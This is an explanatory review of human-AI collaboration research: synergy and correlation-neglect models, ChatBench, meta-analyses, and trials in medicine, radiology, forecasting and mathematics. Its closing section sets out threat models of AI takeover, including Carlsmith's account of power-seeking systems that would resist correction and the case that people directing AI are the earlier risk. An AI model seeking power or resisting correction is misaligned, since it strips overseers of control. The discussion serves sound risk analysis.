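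*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) works out how different the members' strengths need to be for a team to beat both. In its example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease. On average the doctor is off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm by 0.50. Half of the records are of one type, labelled early-stage here, and half are of another, labelled late-stage. The team gives the doctor's judgement a quarter of the weight on early-stage records and three quarters on late-stage ones.

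Suppose the doctor is off by 1.00 on early-stage records and 0.50 on late-stage ones, and the algorithm by 0.35 and 0.65. The team's average error is then 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm's 0.50. Now suppose the doctor is off by 1.15 and 0.35, and the algorithm by 0.20 and 0.80. Neither member's average has changed, and the team uses the same weights, but its error falls to 0.45. It now beats both members because each is much better than the other on one type of record.

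Their general condition, for the case where the algorithm is better on average, comes down to this:

gain over the algorithm = Cov(weight on the person, person's relative advantage) − (gap in average error × average weight on the person)

The covariance is large when the team gives the person more weight on the kinds of case where the person does better than usual compared with the algorithm. The subtracted term is what the team loses by giving a weaker member any weight. In the example, this term is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The covariance is 0.100 in the version without synergy, which gives a net loss of 0.025, and 0.175 in the version with synergy, which gives a net gain of 0.05.

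Two of their impossibility results follow directly. A team that gives the person the same weight on every case has a covariance of zero and can't achieve synergy. A team also can't achieve synergy if one member is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. Synergy is still possible when the same cases are hard for both members, as long as those cases are much harder for one than for the other. The average also hides that the algorithm makes results worse for some patients. On late-stage records, the team is off by 0.46, whereas the doctor alone would have been off by 0.35. Donahue and colleagues prove that every team with synergy has at least one kind of case on which it does no better than the person.

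These results assume that the team's error on each kind of case lies between its members' errors. This rules out errors that cancel each other. For example, if the doctor grades a patient one grade too high and the algorithm one grade too low, their average is correct.

### Combining evidence, and counting it twice

Choosing between two answers also wastes information when each member has part of the evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare disease that a doctor treats only above a certain probability. In an invented case, one patient in 100 has the disease and the doctor treats if the probability is above 50%. What the doctor observes at the bedside multiplies the odds by 20, which raises the probability from 1% to 17%. The AI system's analysis of past cases also multiplies the odds by 20, so it gives 17%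 too. Either member alone would leave the patient untreated, and so would a team that perfectly selected the better of their two answers. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they multiply the odds by 400, which raises the probability to 80%, and the doctor should treat.

If both judgements rest on the same blood test, the AI system's answer adds nothing, and the correct probability is still 17%. A doctor who doesn't realise this, and multiplies the odds by 20 twice, will treat patients even though five in six of them are healthy. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues describe the benefit of AI assistance as the value of the new information it adds, minus a penalty for how badly the person uses it, so assistance makes the person's decisions worse when the penalty exceeds the value.

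A later paper by the same group, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), turns this into a model that predicts when the person, the AI system or the team will do best. The model covers yes-or-no questions for which both answers are equally likely at the start.

The evidence consists of cues, which are separate, imperfect hints about the answer. For a doctor reading an X-ray, they might include a shadow on one lung and the patient's fever. The person and the AI system each have some of the cues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI system's cues that the person already has. If the system has ten cues and the doctor already has five of them, λ is 0.5.

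Each member adds up its cues to get a score, ℓₕ for the person and ℓₐ for the AI system. A positive score favours yes, and a score further from zero means stronger evidence. The scores are logarithms of odds, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the odds in the disease example. A member's capability, τₕ or τₐ, is the number of its cues times how informative each one is. A member with a capability of 1 is right 76% of the time when working alone, and a member with a capability of 2 is right 84% of the time.

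The person sees both scores and answers yes if the weighted sum wₕℓₕ + wₐℓₐ is positive. The weights are:

wₕ = (τₕ − αλτₐ) / (τₕ − α²λ²τₐ)

wₐ = β × τₕ(1 − αλ) / (τₕ − α²λ²τₐ)

Here α is the person's awareness of the overlap, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and β is their trust in the AI system. A person with a β of 1 takes the AI system's evidence at full strength, and one with a lower β discounts it. The person gives each score the weight that would be correct if the overlap were as large as they believe, then multiplies the AI system's weight by β. Someone who sees no overlap and has full trust adds the two scores, giving each a weight of 1. If the members are equally capable and λ is 0.5, the correct weight on each is two thirds.

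### When the person, the team or the AI system does best

A person with full awareness and full trust never makes the team worse than either member. Ignoring the AI system and copying it are both possible ways to weight the evidence, and Kong and colleagues show that the correct weights give the highest accuracy. The team is strictly better than both members unless the AI system already has every cue that the person has. So the simple argument that a team cannot do worse than its AI system holds if the person weighs evidence perfectly, which requires knowing how capable both members are and how much their evidence overlaps. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) explores uncertainty about such things as one reason why real teams rarely achieve synergy.

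A person who ignores the overlap between their own cues and an AI system's can do worse with a better system. Suppose a person is right 76% of the time alone, fully trusts the system, and already has 90% of its cues. With a system that is right 59% of the time, the team is right 75.4% of the time. If the system improves to 65%, the team falls to 75.1%. The improved system has more cues, but nine in ten repeat what the person already knew, and the person counts them as new. The team matches the person's accuracy alone only when the system reaches about 74%.

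These losses are small. Under the model's accuracy formula, someone with full trust who completely ignores the overlap scores at most about 1.5 points lower than they would alone. This double-counting can explain why assistance fails to help, but a large drop in accuracy must have another cause, such as too much trust.

Kong and colleagues calculate thresholds for when each arrangement does best. The table applies these thresholds to a person who is right 76% of the time alone, and it does not account for the overlap. The percentages are the AI system's accuracy alone.

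| Overlap | Trust (β) | Person alone is best | Team is best | AI system alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | never | below 82% | above 82% |
| 50% | 0.5 | never | below 80% | above 80% |
| 90% | 1 | below 74% | 74–77% | above 77% |
| 90% | 0.5 | below 71% | 71–77% | above 77% |

More overlap narrows the range in which the team is best from both ends. Trusting the system less helps when it is weak and mostly repeats what the person already knows. In the example with 90% overlap and a system that is right 65% of the time, halving the trust raises the team's accuracy from 75.1% to 75.8%. But distrust lowers the team's accuracy when the system is strong. With 50% overlap and a system that is right 84% of the time, the team scores 83% if the person has full trust and 80% if they give the system's evidence a quarter of its proper weight. Training people to trust AI more, or less, will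 therefore help with some systems and hurt with others.

In that last example, the AI system has twice as many cues as the person. Half of its cues are also the person's, so it already has all of the person's cues, and the person can only add errors. Unless the overlap is zero, a system that keeps gaining cues must eventually reach this point. If the person keeps ignoring the overlap, the AI system overtakes the team before then. Amin and colleagues conclude that people can postpone this by using AI better.

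### What the model finds in ChatBench

Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). In that study, online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, with a small bonus for each correct answer. Each worker used one of two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Some of the workers answered each question alone before discussing it with the chatbot and answering again. The data cover 643 workers, but the estimates use only 2,199 before-and-after pairs of answers from 315 workers. In each of these pairs, the chatbot had recommended a definite answer.

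AI assistance raised the workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. With GPT-4o, they reached 85.1%, which was less accurate than its recommendations alone, at 88.4%. They were right in 51 cases where GPT-4o was wrong, but wrong in 89 cases where it was right. With Llama, they scored 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for its recommendations alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The workers gave the chatbots' evidence about a quarter of the ideal weight (β = 0.285, with a 95% interval from 0.246 to 0.322). Even at that weight, they followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. The ideal weight is calculated for someone who knows how often the chatbot gets each question right, which the researchers measured by asking it each question up to 50 times. The workers saw only an answer and some reasoning, so the low weight may partly reflect missing information rather than distrust.

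To estimate how much teams would gain from better trust, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's and the chatbot's answers, using the worker's stated confidence and the chatbot's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the chatbot in 92% of disagreements and raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%, still just below GPT-4o's own 88.4%. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because workers could read Llama's reasoning and catch some of its mistakes, which the rule could not do.

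The model's account of double-counting is plausible, but ChatBench barely tests it. The finding that workers underused GPT-4o has better support. The preferred estimates put the overlap at only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so workers had little shared evidence to count twice. The overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. A second method gives 48% and 37%, which also reverses the order of the two chatbots. Estimates of awareness also differ, with α at 0.3 under one method and 1 under the other.

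### What the model leaves out

In the model, the AI system's evidence is fixed before the person sees it, but in a conversation it depends on what the person asks. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts when given the full question. Workers rejected a right answer from GPT-4o in only 36% of these conversations. Most of the errors came from how workers used the chatbot, which gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the worker had left out part of the question. Kong and colleagues' estimates miss some of this because they exclude the 685 pairs in which the chatbot never gave a definite answer.

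Their 88.4% is the accuracy of recommendations that GPT-4o gave in conversation with workers, so it isn't strictly the score of an autonomous AI system. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, which uses the same data, puts GPT-4o's accuracy alone at 71% and finds that workers with GPT-4o beat it. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole question and let it reply freely, which is closer to what a user would get. By that standard, workers with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. The same workers can therefore appear to show synergy or not, depending on how researchers measure the AI system.

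Conversation can also help. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* finds that people did better with a chatbot even on questions that it could not solve alone. If 71% understates what GPT-4o can do, it could have solved some of those questions alone. But Chang and colleagues found something similar with their more generous test. When conversations ended correctly on questions GPT-4o nearly always got wrong alone, it had given the worker the right answer about half the time. The worker's way of asking had apparently helped it find the answer. This effect can't be described as choosing between fixed answers or weighing fixed evidence.

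This benefit disappears when people can't question the system. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* also analyses an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI system's answer and an explanation but could not reply. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain that perfect selection would have given. On every question the AI system got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone.

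## Experiments with people, AI and both on the same task

Any single experiment can mislead, so this section starts with averages over many. The largest collection is the October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, corrected for small samples. Across all 1,955 effects, teams outscored people working alone by g = 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average team does better than about 70% of people working alone. In the 171 effects with an AI-only arm, teams scored worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.35).

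The same researchers' 2024 review gave similar results from different evidence:

| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | mostly not generative | generative only |
| Effects | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 have an AI-only arm |
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against its better member | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Generative systems produce text or images, as chatbots do. Almost no study appears in both collections, so the update is close to an independent repeat with newer technology. The two figures in the last row have overlapping margins of error (−0.39 to −0.07 and −0.52 to −0.18), so they aren't evidence that teams have got worse. The figures for augmentation are harder to compare, because the 2024 review accepted only experiments with all three arms, while most experiments in the update didn't test the AI system alone.

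### What went with better results

In the 2024 review, teams beat both members by 0.46 when people alone outscored the AI system, but fell short of the AI system by 0.54 when it was the stronger member. The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues checked showed the same pattern.

Part of the reason is that most of these teams start from roughly the person's own score and improve on it. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output. Any improvement counts as synergy if the person is the stronger member, but a team with a stronger AI system must first close the whole gap between the two. Those teams beat people alone by 0.74 and fell short of the AI system alone by 0.54, which implies that they closed a little over half of the gap.

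The type of task mattered too. Teams did worse than their better member on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), but better on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (0.19). The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 effects and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task probably isn't (p = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts, such as boilerplate, that an AI system does at least as well as a person.

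Their 2026 update suggests a simpler explanation. In those experiments, AI alone beat people by a wide margin on decision tasks, while the two did about equally well on creation tasks. A team has little gap to make up when its members are close in ability, and creation tasks may favour teams only for that reason.

A trial of open-ended medical work fits this reading. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions about how to treat patients, and those who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher than those who could not. But they took longer and did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone, according to a summary by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*.

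Division of labour is the only feature that the 2026 update links to both augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031). In this arrangement, the person and the AI system handle different parts of the task instead of both answering the same question. The 2024 review found only three experiments that planned such a split in advance, too few to show anything.

A study of chest images split the work between experts and a language model. The model's accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when experts wrote descriptions of the images for it, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026). The experts contributed before the model answered, so the gain did not depend on anyone knowing when to overrule it.

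### How much the averages can support

About 93% of the variation in the 2026 results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.35 is a poor predictor of the result at any particular hospital or firm. Eight of the 54 experiments with an AI-only arm had results far from the rest, and without them the average shortfall shrinks to −0.20. Researchers who include an AI-only arm may also choose tasks on which they expect the AI to do well, which would make synergy look rarer than it is.

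The findings on relative strength, task type and division of labour are exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, although the features tend to occur together, and they did not correct for the number of tests. With dozens of comparisons, a few will reach p = 0.03 by chance. The link between division of labour and synergy is therefore worth testing in an experiment, but it doesn't show that dividing the work causes the gain.

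Small experiments in the update also reported larger gains over people alone than large ones did. This can happen when researchers are more likely to publish small studies that succeed, and it would make augmentation look stronger than it is. The evidence for a similar pattern in synergy is weaker.

For the 2026 update, AI agents screened 15,495 records, chose 420 papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second agent, built on another company's model, checked 30 more. The second agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong average, spread or sample size. These checks would catch frequent errors but could miss rare ones. The requirement that papers be peer-reviewed is a greater concern for anyone using current systems. Publication takes time, so many of the experiments tested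 models that companies have since replaced.

### Doctors working with GPT-4

Medicine has some of the most detailed experiments. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American doctors in late 2023. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases drawn from real patients. For each case, the doctor listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders marked every part without knowing which group the doctor was in.

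Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and doctors without it 74%. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit is still possible. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone three times on each case, and its median score was 92%.

Some of GPT-4's lead may come from the trial's design. Blank entries earned no points, which would hurt a hurried doctor more than a model that fills in every box. The researchers also refined their prompt over several attempts. The doctors wrote their own, so they may never have seen answers as good as those that scored 92%. The trial did not test why the doctors gained so little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats poor prompting as one untested hypothesis, along with doctors sticking to their first impressions and dismissing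 correct suggestions.

The 92% also depends on human work, because clinicians had already examined the patients, ordered the tests and summarised the findings. GPT-4 did better than the doctors at reasoning from a finished summary, which is only part of a diagnosis.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring with 70 doctors and a customised GPT-4. The system analysed the case, listed where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticised both. One group of doctors saw the system's analysis before answering and scored 85%. The other group answered first, then consulted the system and revised their answers, and their scores rose from 75% to 82%.

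The AI system alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract. Neither group's score differed significantly from the AI's, but the AI score comes from only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a gap of a few points. The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who later revised them, so some of their 7-point gain may come from taking a second look at the case.

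The order of work also changed what the AI system contributed. In a sample of cases where it had not seen the doctor's answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time. Where it had seen them, its list included all three 48% of the time, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. A system that repeats the doctor's ideas is less likely to catch the doctor's errors. On the final diagnosis and next steps, consulting the AI system raised the doctor's score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

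AI alone still outperformed teams when a newer model was used. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), clinicians named the right kidney disease among their top three guesses in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1% of cases. The clinicians without AI had no reference sources to consult, which probably lowered their score and made the gain from AI look larger.

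The trials are easier to compare by asking how much of the gap between people alone and AI alone each team closed.

| | People alone | Team | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Customised GPT-4, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87–90% | 47–58% |
| Customised GPT-4, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% | 67–83% |
| GPT-5 on kidney cases | 37% | 58% | 77% | 51% |

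None of the teams scored higher than its AI system, but the share of the gap they closed varied so much that how doctors and AI systems work together deserves attention. Higher scores on written cases may not help patients. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes a large trial in working clinics, where an AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes.

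### Members of the public with a chatbot

People without medical training did even worse with AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 UK adults read scenarios about someone with symptoms. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

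The chatbots alone, when given the full scenarios, named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. Their choice of action was no better than the control group's. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs, so the teams did not achieve augmentation on that measure.

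The transcripts show that right answers were lost at two stages. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, about 26 points less often than when given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the chatbot needed. Participants then failed to use many of the right answers they received, which lowered the success rate by at least another 34 points. Conversations contained an average of 2.2 suggested conditions, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

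The chatbots also responded inconsistently. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The AI-only score of 94.9% is best understood as what the chatbots could do with a good description, because they were given scenarios written by doctors. Much of the shortfall came from participants having to produce that description themselves. A patient at home has no such text to paste into a chatbot. An autonomous AI system would have to get the information by asking the patient, so it could lose some of the same 26 points. When the researchers replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, the results were better than with real people, but the two sets of results were only weakly related.

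### How radiologists use AI advice

Radiologists read the same image as the AI system, which makes it easier to see how they use its advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with an AI system's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists.

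The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates towards them but did not improve their average accuracy. The probabilities helped when the AI system was very confident and hurt when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were confident. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI system did not have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

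Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes that fit this pattern. They gave the AI system's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own even though both came from the same image. This double-counting can explain the harm, but giving the evidence too little weight can't do so alone, because a person who discounts useful evidence still gains something from it. The radiology experiment supports the double-counting explanation much better than ChatBench, which could barely test it.

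The researchers then looked for the best use of these radiologists, given the mistakes they make. They considered routing, a rule that assigns each case to the radiologist alone, the AI system alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI system's prediction. The rule used only that prediction to assign cases, and the calculation included the cost of the radiologist's time. In most cases the best choice was the radiologist alone or the AI system alone. Dividing the cases this way avoids the step at which the radiologists went wrong. The AI system was an image classifier published in 2019. A more accurate one would probably be assigned more cases, but the radiologists' access to clinical history would still be an advantage until the system had it too.

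*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in daily practice as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that most of its alerts were right, or they may have checked them less carefully. Either would make rejections fall, so agreement rates can't show which happened.

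Less careful checking could lead radiologists to miss abnormalities. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that when the AI system had missed an abnormality, radiologists working without it had 32% higher sensitivity (the share of real abnormalities detected) than those who used it. The test set had 60 mammograms, and the AI system made a false-negative error on 14 and a false-positive error on another 14. The study therefore measures how much harm a wrong suggestion does, but it can't show whether the tool helps or harms overall, because a system fit for a clinic would be wrong far less often.

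### Forecasting

In forecasting, people and AI can be combined without anyone having to judge who is right, and the two are now about equally good. On the platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best AI bots on questions from May to August 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring 2026 round, but a year before that it was 20 points.

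A near tie is a good situation for pooling. Metaculus's score depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the average of two forecasts always scores at least halfway between them. If the professionals gave an event 60%, the bots gave it 90% and it happened, the pooled forecast of 75% would score slightly above the halfway point.

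When the two sides are exactly tied, pooling therefore produces synergy whenever their forecasts differ. With a gap of 0.26 points, a pool could have scored at most 0.13 points worse than the professionals. How much it would have gained depends on how much the two sets of forecasts differed. The theorem by Peng and colleagues on the risks of averaging does not apply because it concerns yes-or-no decisions, not scores for probabilities.

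Some AI forecasts are already pools of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) replies that, on questions from prediction markets, the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price, which already combines many people's judgements.

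Of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard, 442 scored worse than the market price they received, and none clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. An AI system that starts from the market price is in effect a human-AI team in which the AI makes the final forecast. This evidence does not show that such teams can beat the humans alone, though correcting for 527 tests could hide a small improvement.

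### Software and mathematics

Most of the experiments above take minutes per case. Longer tasks give people more chances to change direction or catch mistakes, and whether people or AI do better alone can depend on how long the task lasts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts with two hours per task, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours.

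RE-Bench compared people with AI agents and did not test human-AI teams, but its results suggest that the time limit could affect the outcome of an experiment that does. With the same people and agents, the person might add nothing to the team in a two-hour study but a great deal in a 32-hour one. The data science contest described earlier had a similar problem because its time limits were unequal.

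Those RE-Bench results date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved quickly. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation METR that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every seven months. At that rate, an advantage on two-hour tasks would extend to 32-hour tasks after four doublings, or a little over two years.

Completing a task half the time is a low standard for unsupervised work. The tasks that AI systems can complete with 80% reliability are roughly four times shorter, a delay of 14 months if progress continues at the same rate. During that delay, a person who can spot failed attempts may add a lot, even if the AI system does all the work on the successful ones.

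In mathematics, a computer can often do that checking. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). People mostly chose the questions, and the model did the mathematics. It had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026).

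About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project. For those papers, the checker determines whether the proof is correct, so nobody has to weigh a mathematician's judgement against the model's. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. The other papers need readers who can find errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error.

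This was not a controlled experiment, and it did not test mathematicians working with the model on the same problems, so it can't show whether such teams would have solved more than 372. It does show that people can contribute by choosing the problems, without trying to solve them better than the AI system does. That choice determines the purpose of the work, which an accuracy score does not measure.

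### Would training and better tools change the results?

One objection is that these experiments test untrained people using poor interfaces. The medical trials partly support this objection. On the same cases, doctors gained 2 points from an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot and 7 to 10 points from a customised version, while the AI system's own score hardly changed. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the design of their system.

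But the doctors in the two trials also differed in their experience with AI. Of the 25 who received GPT-4 in the first trial, 5 had never used it before and 4 had used it once. In the second trial, only 6 of 70 had never used generative AI. Experience may have helped. In the first trial, doctors who already used the chatbot more than monthly gained 5 points from it, while the others gained nothing, but this is weak evidence because the interval for the 5-point gain runs from −7 to 16. The improvement could come from the interface, experience or both, and either would mean that the first trial underestimated how much AI can help doctors.

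The objection has less support as an explanation for the lack of synergy. The best-performing group of doctors still scored no higher than the AI system alone. Everett and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the system failed to show its comparison of the two analyses in 10% of the cases where the doctor answered first. A third of the doctors in that group never asked it a follow-up question. Fixing these problems might raise the team's score, but no result so far shows that it would exceed the AI system's.

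Better explanations may not be enough either. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 update linked them to larger gains over people alone. The chest-imaging study reported by AuntMinnie shows why such gains may stop short of synergy. When the model's explanations were better, readers rejected fewer of its correct suggestions but accepted more of its wrong ones. Persuasive explanations bring a team closer to the AI system's score, but to exceed it, people have to keep rejecting the wrong suggestions. The more expert readers in the study were better at that.

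Practice on the job could have the same limitation. As the radiologists rejected fewer alerts each year, their decisions moved closer to the tool's output, but accepting every alert would only match the tool's performance. Training would have to teach them which alerts to reject, and that requires finding out afterwards whether they or the AI system was right when they disagreed.

Such training could improve results substantially. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists combined the AI system's predictions with their own information correctly, a radiologist with AI assistance would be the best choice for many more patients. A convincing test would train people on past disagreements, then give them new cases and compare them with the current AI system working alone. The test would have to be quick, because a better AI system can raise the score to beat while people are still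 learning to work with the old one. Emanuel and colleagues think AI alone will probably soon provide better care than doctor-controlled teams on five basic cognitive tasks in medicine, according to epocrates' summary of their August 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA.

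## The argument that people directing AI are the larger near-term risk

The human-AI teams discussed so far were trying to do something useful, such as diagnose a patient or win a chess game. A team trying to do harm can be dangerous even if it performs worse than the AI system would alone. A hospital that cares only about accuracy should keep a doctor in the process only if the team outperforms the AI system alone. But someone planning an attack needs only uplift, meaning that access to an AI system lets them do more than they could without it. If the system would never start an attack by itself, it hardly matters whether it could carry one out better alone.

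Some people conclude that, in the near term, people directing AI systems are a larger risk than AI systems acting by themselves. Their argument starts from an account of the opposite danger. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines whether AI systems could permanently take power from humanity against their designers' intentions. Carlsmith focuses on systems with three properties:

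- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

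AlphaGo plans, but it has no strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A system with all three properties would have a reason to seek power, since power helps with almost any objective, including one its designers didn't intend. It would also resist correction, unlike nuclear contamination, which Carlsmith writes is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, and raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

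The argument about people keeps the three properties but doesn't require the AI system to have all of them:

1. A human-AI team is dangerous if it has advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness, whichever member supplies them.
2. AI systems will gain dangerous capabilities before they can reliably plan and pursue long-term aims.
3. Until then, people can supply what is missing, and some will want to.
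4. So the first grave harms from advanced AI are more likely to come from teams than from AI systems acting by themselves.

A variation on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment illustrates this. In the original, an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world because people and their possessions contain useful material. In the variation, the system excels at organising production but can't plan strategically or understand its own position. A person who wants power writes the step-by-step plans, decides what to do at critical moments, hides the operation and expands it as it succeeds, until everyone else is as powerless as in the original.

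### Earlier and larger are different claims

The argument's premises are about timing, so someone could accept all of it and still want most safety work to go to autonomous systems, especially if that work takes years to produce results. Suppose, with invented figures, that human-AI teams have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year from now on, while autonomous AI has no chance of causing one for three years and a 3% chance each year after that. Over the first three years, the risk is about 3%, all of it from teams. Over ten years, the risk from teams is about 10% and the risk from autonomous AI is about 19%.

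The size of the risk also depends on how severe the harm could be. In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, 80,000 Hours considers AI-enabled cyberwarfare unlikely to threaten humanity's existence by itself, although an attack could give someone access to worse weapons. Defenders of the argument reply that a small group could use AI to take permanent control of everyone else, and that humanity would then have lost its future even though a few people still ruled.

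That reply is right about how bad the outcome would be, but it would probably come later. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that this dependence left people some influence, and that social systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. To escape this dependence, a ruler would need AI systems that can do nearly all of this work with little direction. Systems that good would probably have most of the planning ability that the argument assumes AI lacks. An engineered pandemic is different because nobody has to run anything afterwards. The case that human-AI teams pose the earlier risk is therefore stronger for weapons than for permanent rule.

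The comparison also depends on what counts as directing AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* counts both deliberate harm and reckless deployment as misuse. Under a broad definition, people can seem responsible for almost any AI catastrophe, because every deployed system has someone who decided to deploy it. The argument is more informative if directing an AI system means choosing the aim it pursues.

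### Does it matter who does the planning?

One objection is that a team with all three properties confirms Carlsmith's account instead of challenging it. That account already allows several parts to supply the properties together. In one example, a company automates its chief executive's planning with a program that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, and a third that predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical. The programs plan together, although no single one is trying to run the company. Carlsmith adds that people could do some of these jobs.

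Defenders answer that it matters who does the planning, because this changes how others can respond. Laws and limits on access can stop a person, while preventing an AI system from adopting bad aims is an unsolved technical problem. People who work with AI also have to communicate and move resources, which leaves evidence, and one person can direct only a limited number of systems at once.

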